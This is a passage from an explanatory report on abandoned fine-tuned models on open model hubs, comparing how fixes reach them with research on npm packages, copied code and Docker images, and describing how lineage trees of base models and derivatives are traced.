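# Orphaned fine-tuned models on open model hubs, and whether fixes to a base model reach them

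## Base models, their derivatives and what makes one orphaned

A model hub is a website where people publish and download machine-learning models. The largest is Hugging Face, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes as the main global platform since 2019 for models whose inner workings anyone can download. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. An article on the company's summer report, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), notes that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

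Most publishers can't afford to train a large model from scratch, so many start from one that somebody else has released, called the base model. Whatever they make from its weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) is a derivative, which can itself serve as a base for others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found 146 descendants of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, spread over several generations. If a base model has a flaw, its descendants may share it, and some of their publishers will have stopped maintaining them by the time anyone notices.

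### What a repository holds

Every model on a hub has its own repository, a folder of files under version control. When a publisher saves changes, the version-control program Git records them as a commit. Earlier commits normally stay available, so a user can request the model as it stood at a particular commit.

The weights take up nearly all the space in a model repository. Eight billion of them at 16 bits each come to about 16 gigabytes. The other files are much smaller. A settings file gives the shape of the network (how many layers, how wide), so that software can rebuild it before filling in the weights. The tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces that the network takes as input. Models that hold conversations also need a chat template, a text pattern that turns a list of messages into the input format the developer used in training. Software saves and loads the template together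 with the tokenizer, as Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* explains. Some repositories also include Python code, usually because the standard software libraries do not support the network's design.

A model card is a README file that opens with a block of structured metadata. The publisher can list the licence, the training datasets and, in a field called base_model, the model or models the work started from. Another field, new_version, adds a link to a successor. Publishers can leave any of this out. Laufer and colleagues found a card of some kind on 67% of the 1.86 million models they examined.

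### Four ways of making a derivative

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four relations that a model can have to its base: fine-tune, quantization, merge and adapter.

A publisher makes a fine-tune by training the base model further on new examples, such as medical letters or transcripts of customer service calls. This training can change any of the weights, if only slightly, and the publisher uploads a complete new set.

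Quantization means rounding a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits, without teaching the model any new skill. The eight-billion-weight model above shrinks from 16 gigabytes to roughly 4 when each weight gets 4 bits instead of 16. This often allows a model that would otherwise need a data centre card to run on a laptop. Hugging Face advises publishers to put quantized versions in a separate repository and link them to the original through the base_model field.

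A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. The merged model therefore has several parents, and sometimes many. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one merge with 65 parents.

Fine-tunes, quantizations and merges each contain a full set of weights, so someone who downloads one needs nothing from the base. The base_model entry on the model card helps visitors find related models, but the software that loads the model doesn't use it, so the model runs equally well if the entry is wrong or missing.

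Adapters work differently. The publisher freezes the base and trains a small number of extra weights to go on top. In the best-known method, LoRA, the software replaces a weight matrix *W* inside the network with

*W* + *s*·*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices and *s* is a scaling constant. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that *B* has eight columns and *A* eight rows, the two thin matrices together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Only *B* and *A* go into the repository. The savings can be larger still with other methods: Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* sets an adapter of about 260 kilobytes against the 420 megabytes of its base, the language model BERT.

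An adapter is useless without its base, so its settings file usually names the base, although the format only recommends this. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the loading software reads that name, loads the matching base model and places the adapter on top. The file also has a field for the exact revision of the base, but it is empty in both sample files in Hugging Face's format description, and software that finds no revision normally loads the current version. An adapter can therefore be loaded onto a different version of the base from the one it was trained on, which never happens with a fine-tune or quantization.

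The line between adapters and fine-tunes is not quite fixed, because a publisher can merge an adapter into its base and upload the result. Hugging Face suggests this for cases where users cannot get the base. The merged model is full-sized, and nobody can remove the adapter from it. For tracing a flaw, it behaves like a fine-tune, whatever its model card calls it.

Programmers reuse software differently. A program typically imports a stated version of a library, which stays separate and can be swapped for a newer one. Chen and colleagues contrast this with reusing a model, which usually means performing an operation on it that creates a new object and carries over the old weights and behaviour. A fine-tune has no version number that a programmer can raise to switch to a newer base. Only the adapter, which refers to a base stored elsewhere, comes close to the software pattern.

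### An invented family

A small made-up family keeps these relations concrete. A company called Tarn releases a chat model, Tarn-8B, and three other people build on it.

| Repository | Publisher | How it was made | Weights in the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn-8B | the company Tarn | base model | full set, about 16 GB |
| Tarn-Clinic | a doctoral student | fine-tune of Tarn-8B for summarising medical letters | full set, about 16 GB |
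| Tarn-Clinic-4bit | a hobbyist who repackages popular models | quantization of Tarn-Clinic | full set, about 4 GB |
| Tarn-Contracts | a small software firm | adapter for Tarn-8B, for drafting contracts | adapter only, about 8 MB |

The four form a lineage tree, a graph that links a base model to its derivatives, and those to their own derivatives. Tarn-Clinic-4bit is two steps from the base, and the hobbyist may never have had any contact with Tarn.

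That last arrangement is common in real families. Longpre and colleagues describe intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage the major base models, and who now stand between the original developers and the people who run the models. On the hub's list of trending models in late October 2026, the language model flint showed 14,000 downloads in its developer's repository and 178,000 in a copy that another publisher, Unsloth, had repackaged in GGUF, a file format popular for quantized models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 had 117,000 in the original repository and 1.38 million in a GGUF version made by a research group. Download counts are a rough measure, but in such cases a developer who corrects only the original repository is correcting the less popular copy.

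### Where a flaw can sit

A flaw here means any defect that a responsible publisher would correct. It may be in the weights, in the small files that accompany them, or in the file format and bundled code. How hard it is to repair depends largely on where it is.

Flaws in a model's weights show up in its behaviour. Suppose Tarn-8B has picked up from its training data a habit of confusing micrograms with milligrams. The error is spread across the learned numbers, not written in a line of any file, so removing it means more training or some other change to the weights. The student who made Tarn-Clinic started from those numbers, so the model inherited the habit, though training on medical letters may have weakened or worsened it. Chen and colleagues give two more serious examples of what a base can pass on: a tendency to make things up, and a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular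 input sets off. They write that every descendant of such a base inherits the risk, but only testing a given descendant can show whether it still has the behaviour.

A model's tokenizer, settings or chat template can be wrong even when its weights are sound. For example, the chat templates for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B put different markers around a user's message, and Hugging Face warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. No error message appears when this happens, so a user who gets bad answers is likely to blame the model. A community repository, *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, currently offers a replacement for the official templates of three generations of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. The faults it lists as repaired include rendering errors, wasted tokens and stalls when the model works as an agent. The repair is a single text file and doesn't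 change the weights.

Such a flaw spreads by copying. The template is saved with the tokenizer, so a student who fine-tunes Tarn-8B and uploads the result will normally upload a separate copy of Tarn's flawed template to the new model's repository. An adapter may have no template of its own. Hugging Face's example adapter contains two files, the settings and 6.3 megabytes of weights.

The third location is the container. For years publishers commonly saved weights with pickle, Python's general method for storing objects. A pickle file can include instructions that Python runs on loading, so a malicious publisher can hide a command in it that runs on the user's computer. The newer safetensors format holds only data. Both formats can store exactly the same weights, so converting a pickle file to safetensors removes the danger without changing the model's behaviour. Bundled Python code poses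 a similar risk and can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. If Tarn-8B came with a loading script that had a security hole, any derivative whose repository included a copy of the script would have the same hole.

### Two meanings of "orphaned"

People use the word "orphaned" for two situations that have little to do with each other.

In the first case, the publisher has stopped maintaining the derivative. The doctoral student graduates, starts a job and no longer reads messages about Tarn-Clinic. People can still download and run the model, and its base may be well maintained, but nobody will act on reports of faults in the derivative. From here on, "orphaned derivative" refers to this case.

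In the second, the base has been deleted. Deletions are common on Hugging Face. Chen and colleagues counted about 6,190 deleted models a week in snapshots from the spring of 2025, although seven in ten of those had no recorded relatives. If its base is deleted, an adapter such as Tarn-Contracts may stop loading, because the address in its settings file no longer works. Tarn-Clinic would keep working, but visitors could no longer check where it came from. This report always describes such a derivative as one whose base has been deleted, because its publisher may still be attentive. The software firm behind Tarn-Contracts, for example, might start looking for a copy of the missing weights the same morning.

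The first condition is hard to establish because a model that never changes is not necessarily abandoned. Software needs regular attention partly because the systems around it change, but a model's weights may need no further work once training has ended. Changing them would also upset everyone who had tested their own product against the earlier version. Publishers often release improvements as a new model in a new repository, which is what the new_version field is for, so the old repository can stay unchanged while its publisher is still active. For example, facebook/sam3, Meta's model for outlining objects in images, last changed on 20 November 2025. Eleven months later it was on the hub's trending list with 1.89 million downloads.

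Those downloads do not prove that anyone at Meta is looking after the model, or even that people are using it, since automated systems fetch models too. Longpre and colleagues mention that routine tests for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, repeatedly download one small old model. The case does show that an old last commit is not enough to conclude that a model has been abandoned. A recent commit is not good evidence of care either, because it may only correct a typing error in the model card. For flaws, the maintenance that matters is the publisher's readiness to respond, which outsiders can see only once there is something to respond to. If a derivative has no known flaw and its publisher is silent, it might be finished or orphaned, and outsiders cannot tell which.

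Suppose Tarn discovers the confusion over micrograms and uploads corrected weights for Tarn-8B. The student has left, the hobbyist is busy with newer models, and the software firm still answers messages. How much the correction helps depends on three things Tarn cannot learn from its own repository: how many of the model's descendants have the flaw, since further training may have altered it; who, if anyone, still maintains them; and whether the corrected version reaches them and the people who run them.

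## What research on software packages shows about abandonment and patching

Tarn's questions arose with software packages before model hubs existed. Programmers have long published reusable code as packages, and some have stopped maintaining them while other people's projects still relied on them. Packages also have better records than models do. A package registry keeps the date of every release, and a project normally lists the packages it uses in a file whose history anyone can read. Researchers can therefore count how many projects still use a package when its maintainer leaves, and how many install a fix. Much of this work concerns npm, the registry for JavaScript, which held more than a million packages in 2020. Programmers call a package that a project needs a dependency, and the project a dependent of that package.

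### Telling an abandoned package from a finished one

A lack of updates is as ambiguous for a package as for a model, since the code may simply be complete. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues therefore used two tests to count only clear cases of abandonment.

A package met the first test if its maintainers had announced its abandonment by archiving its GitHub repository, adding a "no maintenance intended" badge, or writing something like "no longer maintained" in the first ten lines of the README. The researchers manually checked any README notice that no other signal supported.

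The second test classed a package as abandoned if it had at least two years of regular work, with ten or more commits, issue comments or closed issues a year, followed by two years with none. The researchers used the date of the last commit as the date of abandonment. They also tried looser versions, but allowing even three commits a year included too many packages that were complete and still received occasional attention.

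The researchers applied both tests to the 36,164 packages that were widely used, meaning those with at least 10,000 downloads in some month between January 2015 and December 2020. They excluded packages with too little recorded activity to judge and some that shared a repository with other packages, which left 28,100. Of these, 4,108 (15%) met one of the tests within the six years. The true share is probably higher, because a package that faded gradually could escape both tests, and the activity test could detect abandonment only in the middle two years of the period. Popularity did not protect packages from abandonment, since the abandoned ones had much the same peak downloads and GitHub stars as the rest.

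*Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser test and finds a much larger number. It counts a library in the main Java registry as abandoned if it had no release in the two years to September 2024. By that test, 206,768 of 403,048 libraries, just over half, were abandoned. In each year from 2015 to 2021, between 20.9% and 24.4% of the active libraries had their last release. Roughly a quarter of the libraries created in those years lasted no more than twelve months.

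The gap between 15% and 51% probably has more to do with method than with programming languages. Miller and colleagues studied popular packages and looked for positive evidence that work had stopped, while the Maven figures include obscure libraries and finished ones that need no further releases. Hasan and colleagues accept that their rule can misjudge stable libraries. They add that only 6.6% of the libraries ever had a gap of more than two years between releases, so few of the inactive ones are likely to resume releases.

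Both methods depend on a record of regular work that then stops. Hasan and colleagues left out libraries with a single release, and Miller and colleagues dropped packages that had never had much activity. The doctoral student behind Tarn-Clinic published the model in a single upload, so both studies would have excluded it. Neither percentage can therefore be used as an estimate of the share of derivatives that are orphaned.

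### What dependents did about it

To find affected projects, Miller and colleagues searched World of Code, an index of nearly all public source code. They found about two million projects that had at some time listed one of the abandoned packages as a dependency. In a random sample of 60,000 of these projects, 8,305 still depended on the package when it was abandoned, and 2,288 of those had at least one commit afterwards.

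Scaled up to the full two million, this comes to about 283,000 exposed projects, of which about 78,000 were still active. Nearly three quarters of the exposed projects had become inactive before the package was abandoned. The average abandoned package had only 19 active direct dependents. The researchers think a departing maintainer could write to that many if a tool existed to find them. Their count leaves out projects that depend on an abandoned package only through another package.

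By September 2023, only 419 of the 2,288 active dependents had removed the abandoned package. To judge whether this was unusually low, the researchers used the same method to track responses to ordinary new releases and to releases that fixed a known vulnerability.

| Event | Response counted | Active dependents in the sample | Share that responded | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
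| Package abandoned | removing the package | 2,288 | 18% | 13.5 months |
| Ordinary new release | updating | 7,916 | 17% | 10.5 months |
| Security patch released | updating | 3,857 | 44% | 8.5 months |

The average times cover only the projects that responded. The shares include projects that stopped work a month after the event and had little chance to respond, and a project observed for eight years counts the same as one observed for three.

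Survival analysis corrects for both. Medical researchers developed it for trials in which some patients leave before the end. Its standard estimate, called Kaplan–Meier, gives the probability *S*(*t*) that a project has still not responded by time *t*:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*), taken over all response times *tᵢ* up to *t*

Here *dᵢ* is the number of projects that respond at time *tᵢ*, and *nᵢ* is the number that are still active and have not responded just before then. Suppose ten projects depend on a package. One removes it in month 3, so *S* falls to 0.9. Four others then become inactive. In month 12, one of the remaining five removes it, and *S* falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The estimated share of projects that respond within a year, if they stay active, is therefore 28%, although only two of the ten responded.

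In Miller and colleagues' survival curves, developers removed abandoned packages about as readily as they installed ordinary updates, and they installed security patches sooner and more often. For a model hub, however, the plain share of projects that made each change may be more useful. Survival analysis stops counting a project once it goes quiet, but the project's users still have the old code, and people who download an orphaned derivative are in the same position.

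### Whether a notice helps

Miller and colleagues used the two tests for abandonment to compare packages whose maintainers had announced the end of maintenance with packages that fell silent. Their Cox regression compares the rates at which groups respond while holding other characteristics constant. At any given time, a project that still depended on an abandoned package was 1.58 times as likely to remove it if the maintainers had made an announcement (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). This ratio compares the speed of removal, so it does not mean that 58% more projects had removed the package by the end.

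The result is plausible, but it does not prove that the notice caused the difference. Maintainers choose whether to write a notice, and those who do may also recommend a replacement. The regression controlled for characteristics of the dependent projects, such as their age and activity, but not for those of the abandoned packages. The study also counts time from the notice when an abandonment is announced, but from the last commit when it is silent, and dependents could not have known at that point that no more commits would follow. This difference may explain some of the gap. Still, writing a notice takes a departing maintainer little effort, and the researchers recommend it.

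The odds that a project removed an abandoned package within two years were about 43% higher for each standard deviation increase on a scale of good project practices, such as having contribution guidelines and a code of conduct. Projects that kept their other dependencies up to date were also more likely to remove abandoned ones. Using an automated dependency tool made no significant difference, perhaps because such tools mostly reported outdated or vulnerable packages and did not flag abandoned ones.

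A developer may have good reasons to keep an abandoned package. For *Designing Abandabot*, Miller, He and colleagues interviewed 22 maintainers of JavaScript projects about specific packages they relied on. The maintainers weighed four things: how important the package's function was to the project, how deeply it was built into the code, whether good alternatives existed, and whether outside changes would eventually force them to act. A small formatting tool that still works may cause no trouble for years, while a package that has to keep up with changes in web browsers can become a problem much sooner.

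The researchers proposed a tool, Abandabot, that would warn a project only about abandoned dependencies that matter to it. Developers already receive so many automated alerts that they ignore many of them, and the interviewees did not want to label each dependency by hand. The researchers therefore used a language model to build a classifier that predicts, from how a project uses a package, whether losing the package's maintainers would matter to that project. They tested the classifier with 124 other maintainers and found it effective at predicting the maintainers' judgements.

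Users of Tarn-Clinic would differ on the same four considerations. A hospital that has built its letter system around the model has much more at stake than someone who tried it once. However, the hospital might have nothing to react to until someone discovers the confusion over micrograms.

### Fixes that install themselves

The 44% figure for security patches leaves out the most common way patches arrive, which is automatic installation through version ranges. An npm project can specify either an exact version of a package or a range. For example, ^1.4.2 allows any version from 1.4.2 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. If the maintainers publish a fix as 1.4.3, npm can install it the next time somebody builds the project, without anyone deciding to update.

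Miller and colleagues wanted to observe decisions, so they excluded every case in which a project's version range already allowed the new release. They note in a footnote that automatic updating would account for an additional 33% of ordinary updates and an additional 70% of security patches, all of them immediate.

If those percentages refer to all the cases, as the paper's discussion suggests, about 83% of active dependents eventually received the security patch, since 70% got it automatically and 44% of the remaining 30% installed it by hand. For ordinary updates, the total would be a little under 45%. Both totals may be lower in practice, because many projects keep a lock file that records the exact versions in use, which can delay an update until someone refreshes the file.

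This automatic route is the biggest difference between packages and models. Only one of Tarn-8B's three derivatives, the adapter Tarn-Contracts, could pick up corrected weights this way, and the firm would not have tested the adapter with those weights.

Fine-tunes, quantizations and merges are more fairly compared with the 44% of cases in which somebody had to act, and even that comparison is probably too generous. A programmer can install a patch by changing a version number and running some tests, but the doctoral student would have to fine-tune the corrected Tarn-8B from the start, provided the medical letters were still available.

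Automatic updating also doesn't help when a package is abandoned, because a version range can only bring in new releases of that same package, and there are none.

### Delays along the chain

A finished fix can take a long time to reach the projects that need it. Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2019) traced how fixes to npm packages spread. The final version of their study uses data up to August 2020.

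Some of the delay comes before a fix is released. A contributor to socket.io, a library for network communication, fixed a vulnerability in 2012. The maintainers accepted the change on 27 April and released it on 25 July, 89 days later. Fixes also tend to be released together with other changes. In a sample of 231 releases that contained a fix, the fix had a median length of 10 lines, while the release as a whole changed 219. A developer who wants the fix has to accept the other changes too, and may not notice the fix in the release notes.

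Further delay comes from dependents that have fallen behind, because updating is harder when more has changed since the version they use. Maintainers had published most of the fixes as patch releases, the smallest step in npm's version numbering, which should not break dependent code. Among the dependents that reacted to such a release, only 21% could adopt it as a patch update. About 37% had to move up a minor version and 22% a major one, since they were still on older versions of the package. The other 20% removed the dependency.

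The researchers then measured how the delay builds up over several generations of packages. For fixes on a package's newest branch, these were the median lags:

| Position of the dependent | Median lag |
|---|---|
| Uses the repaired package directly | 164 days |
| Two steps away | 157 days |
| Three steps away | 130 days |
| Four or more steps away | 112 days |

Distant projects still received the fix later, even though the lag fell with each step. Chinthanet and colleagues measured each step separately, so a project three steps away waits through all three. The medians cannot simply be added, but the total is likely to be more than a year. Direct dependents took a median of 91 days to adopt fixes for high-severity vulnerabilities, 194 days for medium and 123 days for low, so developers did not consistently adopt the more serious fixes faster. All these figures cover only projects that adopted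 the fix.

A lineage tree has the same structure. The hobbyist behind Tarn-Clinic-4bit cannot quantize a corrected Tarn-Clinic until the student produces one. If the student never does, the hobbyist can only leave the quantized model as it is, withdraw it, or repair Tarn-Clinic without the student's help.

### Copied code that keeps an old flaw

In the cases so far, the dependent project keeps a link to the package it uses. Programmers also reuse code by copying a file or a whole library into their own repository, after which changes to one version don't automatically reach the other. Fine-tuning is closer to this kind of reuse, because the new repository contains its own copy of the original.

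In *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus call a flaw an orphan vulnerability if it survives in copied code after somebody has discovered and fixed it in another project. "Orphan" here describes the flaw, and the project that contains the copy may still be maintained.

Their tool computes a fingerprint of every version of a file from before and after the fix, then searches World of Code for projects with matching files. They tried it on four vulnerabilities. One was in libpng, a library for reading PNG images, and its maintainers fixed it in August 2017. More than three years later, 63,441 projects still had a potentially vulnerable version of the file, and 458 had the corrected one. Another 28,376 had removed the file, and 20,274 had changed it in ways the tool could not classify. These figures include forks, which are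 copies of whole projects that GitHub users often make for a small change and then never touch again.

For a fairer picture, the researchers looked for independent projects that had been active within the previous 18 months and found 1,457. They picked 88 at random, confirmed that 82 still contained the flaw, and offered each of those a ready-to-apply patch. Seven maintainers accepted it, one installed a newer libpng instead, and two replied that they would keep the code they had. The other 72 did not answer, though some may have responded later, since the researchers waited no more than two weeks.

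GitHub's automatic checker, Dependabot, had not flagged the problem in any of them, because it reads the list of packages a project declares, and a copied file is not on that list.

Heartbleed had a much better outcome than the libpng case. This flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL became world news in 2014. Seven years later, it remained in 121 projects, while 3,156 had the corrected file. All but eight of the 121 were forks or clones with no activity since before the fix. Publicity probably accounts for much of the difference, though two cases are too few to be sure.

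Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, this time excluding ordinary forks. They began with 3,615 vulnerabilities and found more than three million copies of 3,014 of the affected files in about 719,000 projects. Projects had later replaced 3.3% of the copies with the corrected version. Another 2.3% had changed in some other way, and 94.4% had never changed. Half of the corrected copies received the fix within 80 days, but the average was 459 days because some took years.

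Those percentages may overstate the risk. The dataset did not record when each flaw first appeared, so the researchers counted every version of a file from before the fix, including some that may have predated the flaw. A project can also contain a vulnerable file and never run it. Of the projects, 71% had a single author, and the median project was active for one month, so many were probably experiments or coursework that nobody relied on.

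Contact worked better with popular projects. The researchers wrote to those that still had the vulnerable file and had published an address for security reports. Two thirds of these replied, and half had fixed the problem a month after the disclosure. That is much better than seven in 82, but unlike the earlier group, these projects had invited such messages. Only 1.7% of all the projects with copied flaws had any security policy.

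On a model hub, a search for exact copies would find derivatives whose publishers had copied Tarn's faulty chat template or loading script unchanged, because the fingerprints would match. It would miss derivatives that inherited a fault through the weights. Further training changes the numbers in the weights file, so the weights of Tarn-Clinic would not match those of Tarn-8B, even though most of Tarn-Clinic's behaviour comes from Tarn-8B.

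### Container images built on old parents

A container image bundles an application with the operating system and libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on any computer. In Docker, the best-known system for making images, the build recipe is called a Dockerfile and normally begins by naming a parent image. The new image contains everything in the parent, including its vulnerabilities. A finished image can't be patched in place, so its publisher has to rebuild it to pick up fixes to the parent. Fine-tuned models depend on their base models in the same way, and both images and models can form chains of several generations.

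Many publishers do not rebuild their Docker images often. In *The Docker Hub Image Inheritance Network*, Opdebeeck, Lesy and colleagues compared 636,625 images from the official collection and the thousand most popular community ones. They contrast Docker's fixed link between child and parent with npm's version ranges. When built, 54% of child images used the newest available version of their parent. By March 2023, 70% of the most recent child images used an outdated parent, with a median lag of 5.63 months.

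When a parent image in Docker's official collection changes, an automated pipeline rebuilds the official images that depend on it. In *Death Is Not the End*, Tekin, Suciu and colleagues tracked how well this worked for 137 applications between January 2018 and July 2024. A rebuild typically followed within a day of the parent's update, but when a maintainer had to move to a new parent by hand, the median delay was 74 days.

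Automatic rebuilds eventually fixed 63.8% of the vulnerabilities that images had inherited from their parents. Maintainers fixed another 4.5% by switching to a different parent and 3.3% by repairing the faulty component in the child, leaving 28.4% unresolved. Thirty days after public disclosure, 78% were still open. Even a fast rebuild can only pass on fixes that the parent already has, and Tekin and colleagues attribute much of the delay to slow fixes in the parent images.

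A parent reaches its end of life when its maintainers stop updating it but leave it available for download. Rebuilding the child then brings in the same old parent, along with its unfixed flaws. This affected 11% of inherited vulnerabilities. The share was 10% for flaws from the immediate parent, 14% for those from two steps up, and 23% for those from three or more. After the parent's end of life, maintainers fixed fewer than 1% of the affected vulnerabilities by other means, and the flaws remained for another 303 days on average.

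One such break affected an official image of the database OrientDB, which was built on a Java image that was itself built on Debian. The Java image reached its end of life on 2 August 2022. Debian patched a serious vulnerability three weeks later, but the patch could not reach OrientDB through the retired Java image. OrientDB's users got it on 15 September, after the maintainers had moved to a different Java image. A more specialised image built on the OrientDB one was also cut off from Debian's patches, although its recipe never mentioned the retired Java image.

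Automation may encourage people to wait. In 27 of 54 online discussions about unpatched official images, the maintainers said they were waiting for an update to the parent image, even where they could have applied a fix themselves. In nine others, users and maintainers were unsure whose job it was. If a user reported the microgram error to the hobbyist behind Tarn-Clinic-4bit, the hobbyist might well refer them to the student, and the student might point to Tarn.

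Official images are the best case because Docker reviews them and runs the pipeline. Tekin and colleagues also followed 16 popular unofficial images for a month. Their publishers often rebuilt them on a schedule or by hand, and the median unofficial image had 703 known vulnerabilities, compared with 107 for official counterparts. Most people who publish derivatives on a model hub are more like the publishers of unofficial images.

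Fine-tuned models are harder to rebuild than containers. A Dockerfile is a complete recipe that a machine can follow unattended. Quantization is similar, since a script that rounded the old weights can round the corrected ones. Making Tarn-Clinic again takes the training letters, suitable hardware and somebody who can judge whether the new model still summarises properly. Even rebuilt containers need checking. Maintainers later reversed about 4% of their manual moves to a new parent image, in some cases because the application no longer worked.

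### What takes the place of these mechanisms on a model hub

Like a copied file or a container image, a fine-tune carries a full copy of what it came from. Unlike most copied code, it may also have a model card that names the base, but no software acts on that name when the base changes.

| Mechanism for packages or containers | How it carries a fix | Nearest counterpart on a model hub |
|---|---|---|
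| Version ranges | npm installs any newer release that falls within the range | An adapter whose settings give no revision loads the current base. Fine-tunes, quantizations and merges have no counterpart, because they contain their own weights. |
| Security advisories | An advisory names a package and its affected versions, so a tool can compare them with a project's list of dependencies | The base_model field names the base, if the publisher filled it in. Someone would still have to find out which version of the base the derivative came from, and whether the flaw survived further training. |
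| Update bots | A bot proposes a new version number, and the maintainer accepts or declines | A bot could propose a corrected chat template or settings file. For a flaw in a fine-tune's weights it has no number to change. |
| Deprecation notices | The maintainer marks a package as unsupported, and npm can show the message during installation | A publisher can write a note on the model card or link to a successor in the new_version field. Both depend on a publisher who is still there to do it. |
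| Automatic rebuilds of container images | A pipeline reruns the child's build recipe when its parent changes | A script could do this for a quantization. A fine-tune also needs its training data, computing time and new tests. |

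## Tracing and counting the descendants of a base model

Before Tarn can warn anyone about the confusion over micrograms, it has to know which models came from Tarn-8B. Hugging Face has no independent record of this, only the base_model entries that publishers choose to fill in and the models themselves. Researchers have used the entries to map model families on the hub, and have begun to compare the models directly to find links that publishers left out.

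### From model cards to a lineage tree

When a publisher names a base on the model card, the model's tags show both the base and the model's relation to it. A fine-tune's tag begins with `base_model:finetune:` and ends with the parent's name. A program can download the tags of every model on the hub and record each base-model tag as a link from parent to child. Tarn-Clinic's tag links it to its parent, Tarn-8B, and Tarn-Clinic-4bit's tag links it to Tarn-Clinic. To list the descendants of Tarn-8B, the program finds its children, then their children, and so on until it finds no more.

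Some publishers leave out the tag but name the base elsewhere. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the tags first, then the base named in an adapter's settings file, then two other fields from the model card. Tarn-Contracts could still appear in the tree if the firm behind it left the model card blank, because its adapter's settings file names the base.

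Even when publishers fill in the field, none of its four relations fits a model that somebody has only converted to another file format. Chen and colleagues give the example of mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B, a straight conversion of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. Its metadata names the correct parent but wrongly labels the model a fine-tune.

Developers also tend not to record links between their own releases. Wei and colleagues note that the step from Qwen2 to Qwen3 may not appear in the metadata, and Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as separate families because each is its own base model on the hub. Separating them is often right for tracing a flaw in the weights, since two separately trained sizes have no weights in common. But their developer may have trained both on the same data or given them the same chat template. A fault in the data or template could then affect both families,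 but the lineage tree would not connect them.

### How many links publishers leave out

Chen and colleagues checked the accuracy of the field by hand. They drew a random sample of 378 from the 24,686 text-generation models in the top 10% by downloads. Two of the researchers independently looked up each model's origins on developers' websites, in GitHub repositories and elsewhere, and a third settled their disagreements.

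Publishers declared a base for 177 of the 378 models, and 172 of those declarations were correct, a precision of 97.2%. Of the 201 models with no declared base, 79 turned out to be derivatives. Recall was therefore 68.5%, or 172 of the 251 derivatives that were either correctly declared or undeclared. Even large companies leave the field empty, as Google did for gemma-2b-it, which had no link to the base model it was fine-tuned from.

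A base model listed on a popular model's card is therefore usually correct, but an empty field is only weak evidence that the model has no base. Because the sample is small, the recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 74%.

These two rates allow a rough correction. If a hub has *N* recorded links, about *N* × precision of them are correct. Those correct links make up only a fraction of all the true ones, and that fraction is the recall. So

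true links ≈ recorded links × precision ÷ recall

The audit's figures give a multiplier of 0.972 ÷ 0.685, or about 1.42. In June 2025 the recorded family of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had 13,725 models, or 13,724 descendants without the base model itself. Multiplying by 1.42 gives about 19,500 descendants, so about 5,700 may be missing from the record. The uncertainty in the recall alone gives a range of 18,000 to 21,300 for the total.

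Even that may be too low for a family with several generations, because one missing link can hide a whole branch. If the student leaves the field on Tarn-Clinic empty, Tarn-8B's recorded family loses both Tarn-Clinic and Tarn-Clinic-4bit, even though the hobbyist filled in the field on Tarn-Clinic-4bit correctly. Suppose publishers at every step declare the base 68.5% of the time, independently of one another. A search from the original base would then find 68.5% of its children, 47% of its grandchildren and 32% of the generation after that, so the simple formula works best for direct children.

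### Why the audit may not fit the rest of the hub

The audited models were all popular text generators, but most models on the hub have few downloads, and a third of the fine-tunes with a known task work with images. Publishers of obscure models may be less careful, and about a third of all models have no card on which to name a base. However, Laufer and colleagues found wording typical of automatically generated cards on about 30% of derivatives. If the training software also fills in the base, hurried publishers who rely on it may record the base more reliably than careful publishers who write the card by hand.

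The audit's rates lead to very different estimates of how many models on the hub are derivatives. Chen and colleagues found a recorded base for 540,838 of 1,817,398 models, from which the formula above gives about 767,000 true derivatives. Another estimate starts from the models that declare no base. In the audit, 79 of 201 such models (39%) were derivatives. If the same share held for the hub's 1.28 million models with no recorded base, about 500,000 of them would be derivatives, bringing the total to just over a million.

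Both calculations give the same answer for the 378 audited models. They differ for the full hub because only 30% of all models name a base, compared with 47% of the audited ones. Either the unpopular models include fewer derivatives, or their publishers leave more of them undeclared. An audit of unpopular models could show which explanation is right.

### Working out a missing parent from the weights

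If a publisher hasn't named the base model, the settings file may help identify it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses such files to fill in missing metadata and reconstruct the links between models. The design of the network can't identify the base by itself, because many unrelated base models share a design, but the weights are more distinctive.

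In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) describe a four-step method for tracing how models descend from one another using only their weights. They had found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their origins.

1. Measure how far apart every two models are. For each layer, the program computes the distance between the two sets of weights, and then it averages over the layers. For models made with LoRA, it uses the rank of the difference between the weights instead, since a LoRA adapter can only change a weight matrix by a matrix of low rank.
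2. Split the models into families. Models from different families are much further apart than relatives.
3. Estimate which of two relatives came first. Distance is the same in both directions, so the program needs another clue. Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a set of numbers has more extreme values. They found that it goes up during broad initial training and comes down during fine-tuning, so a fine-tune normally has a lower value than its parent.
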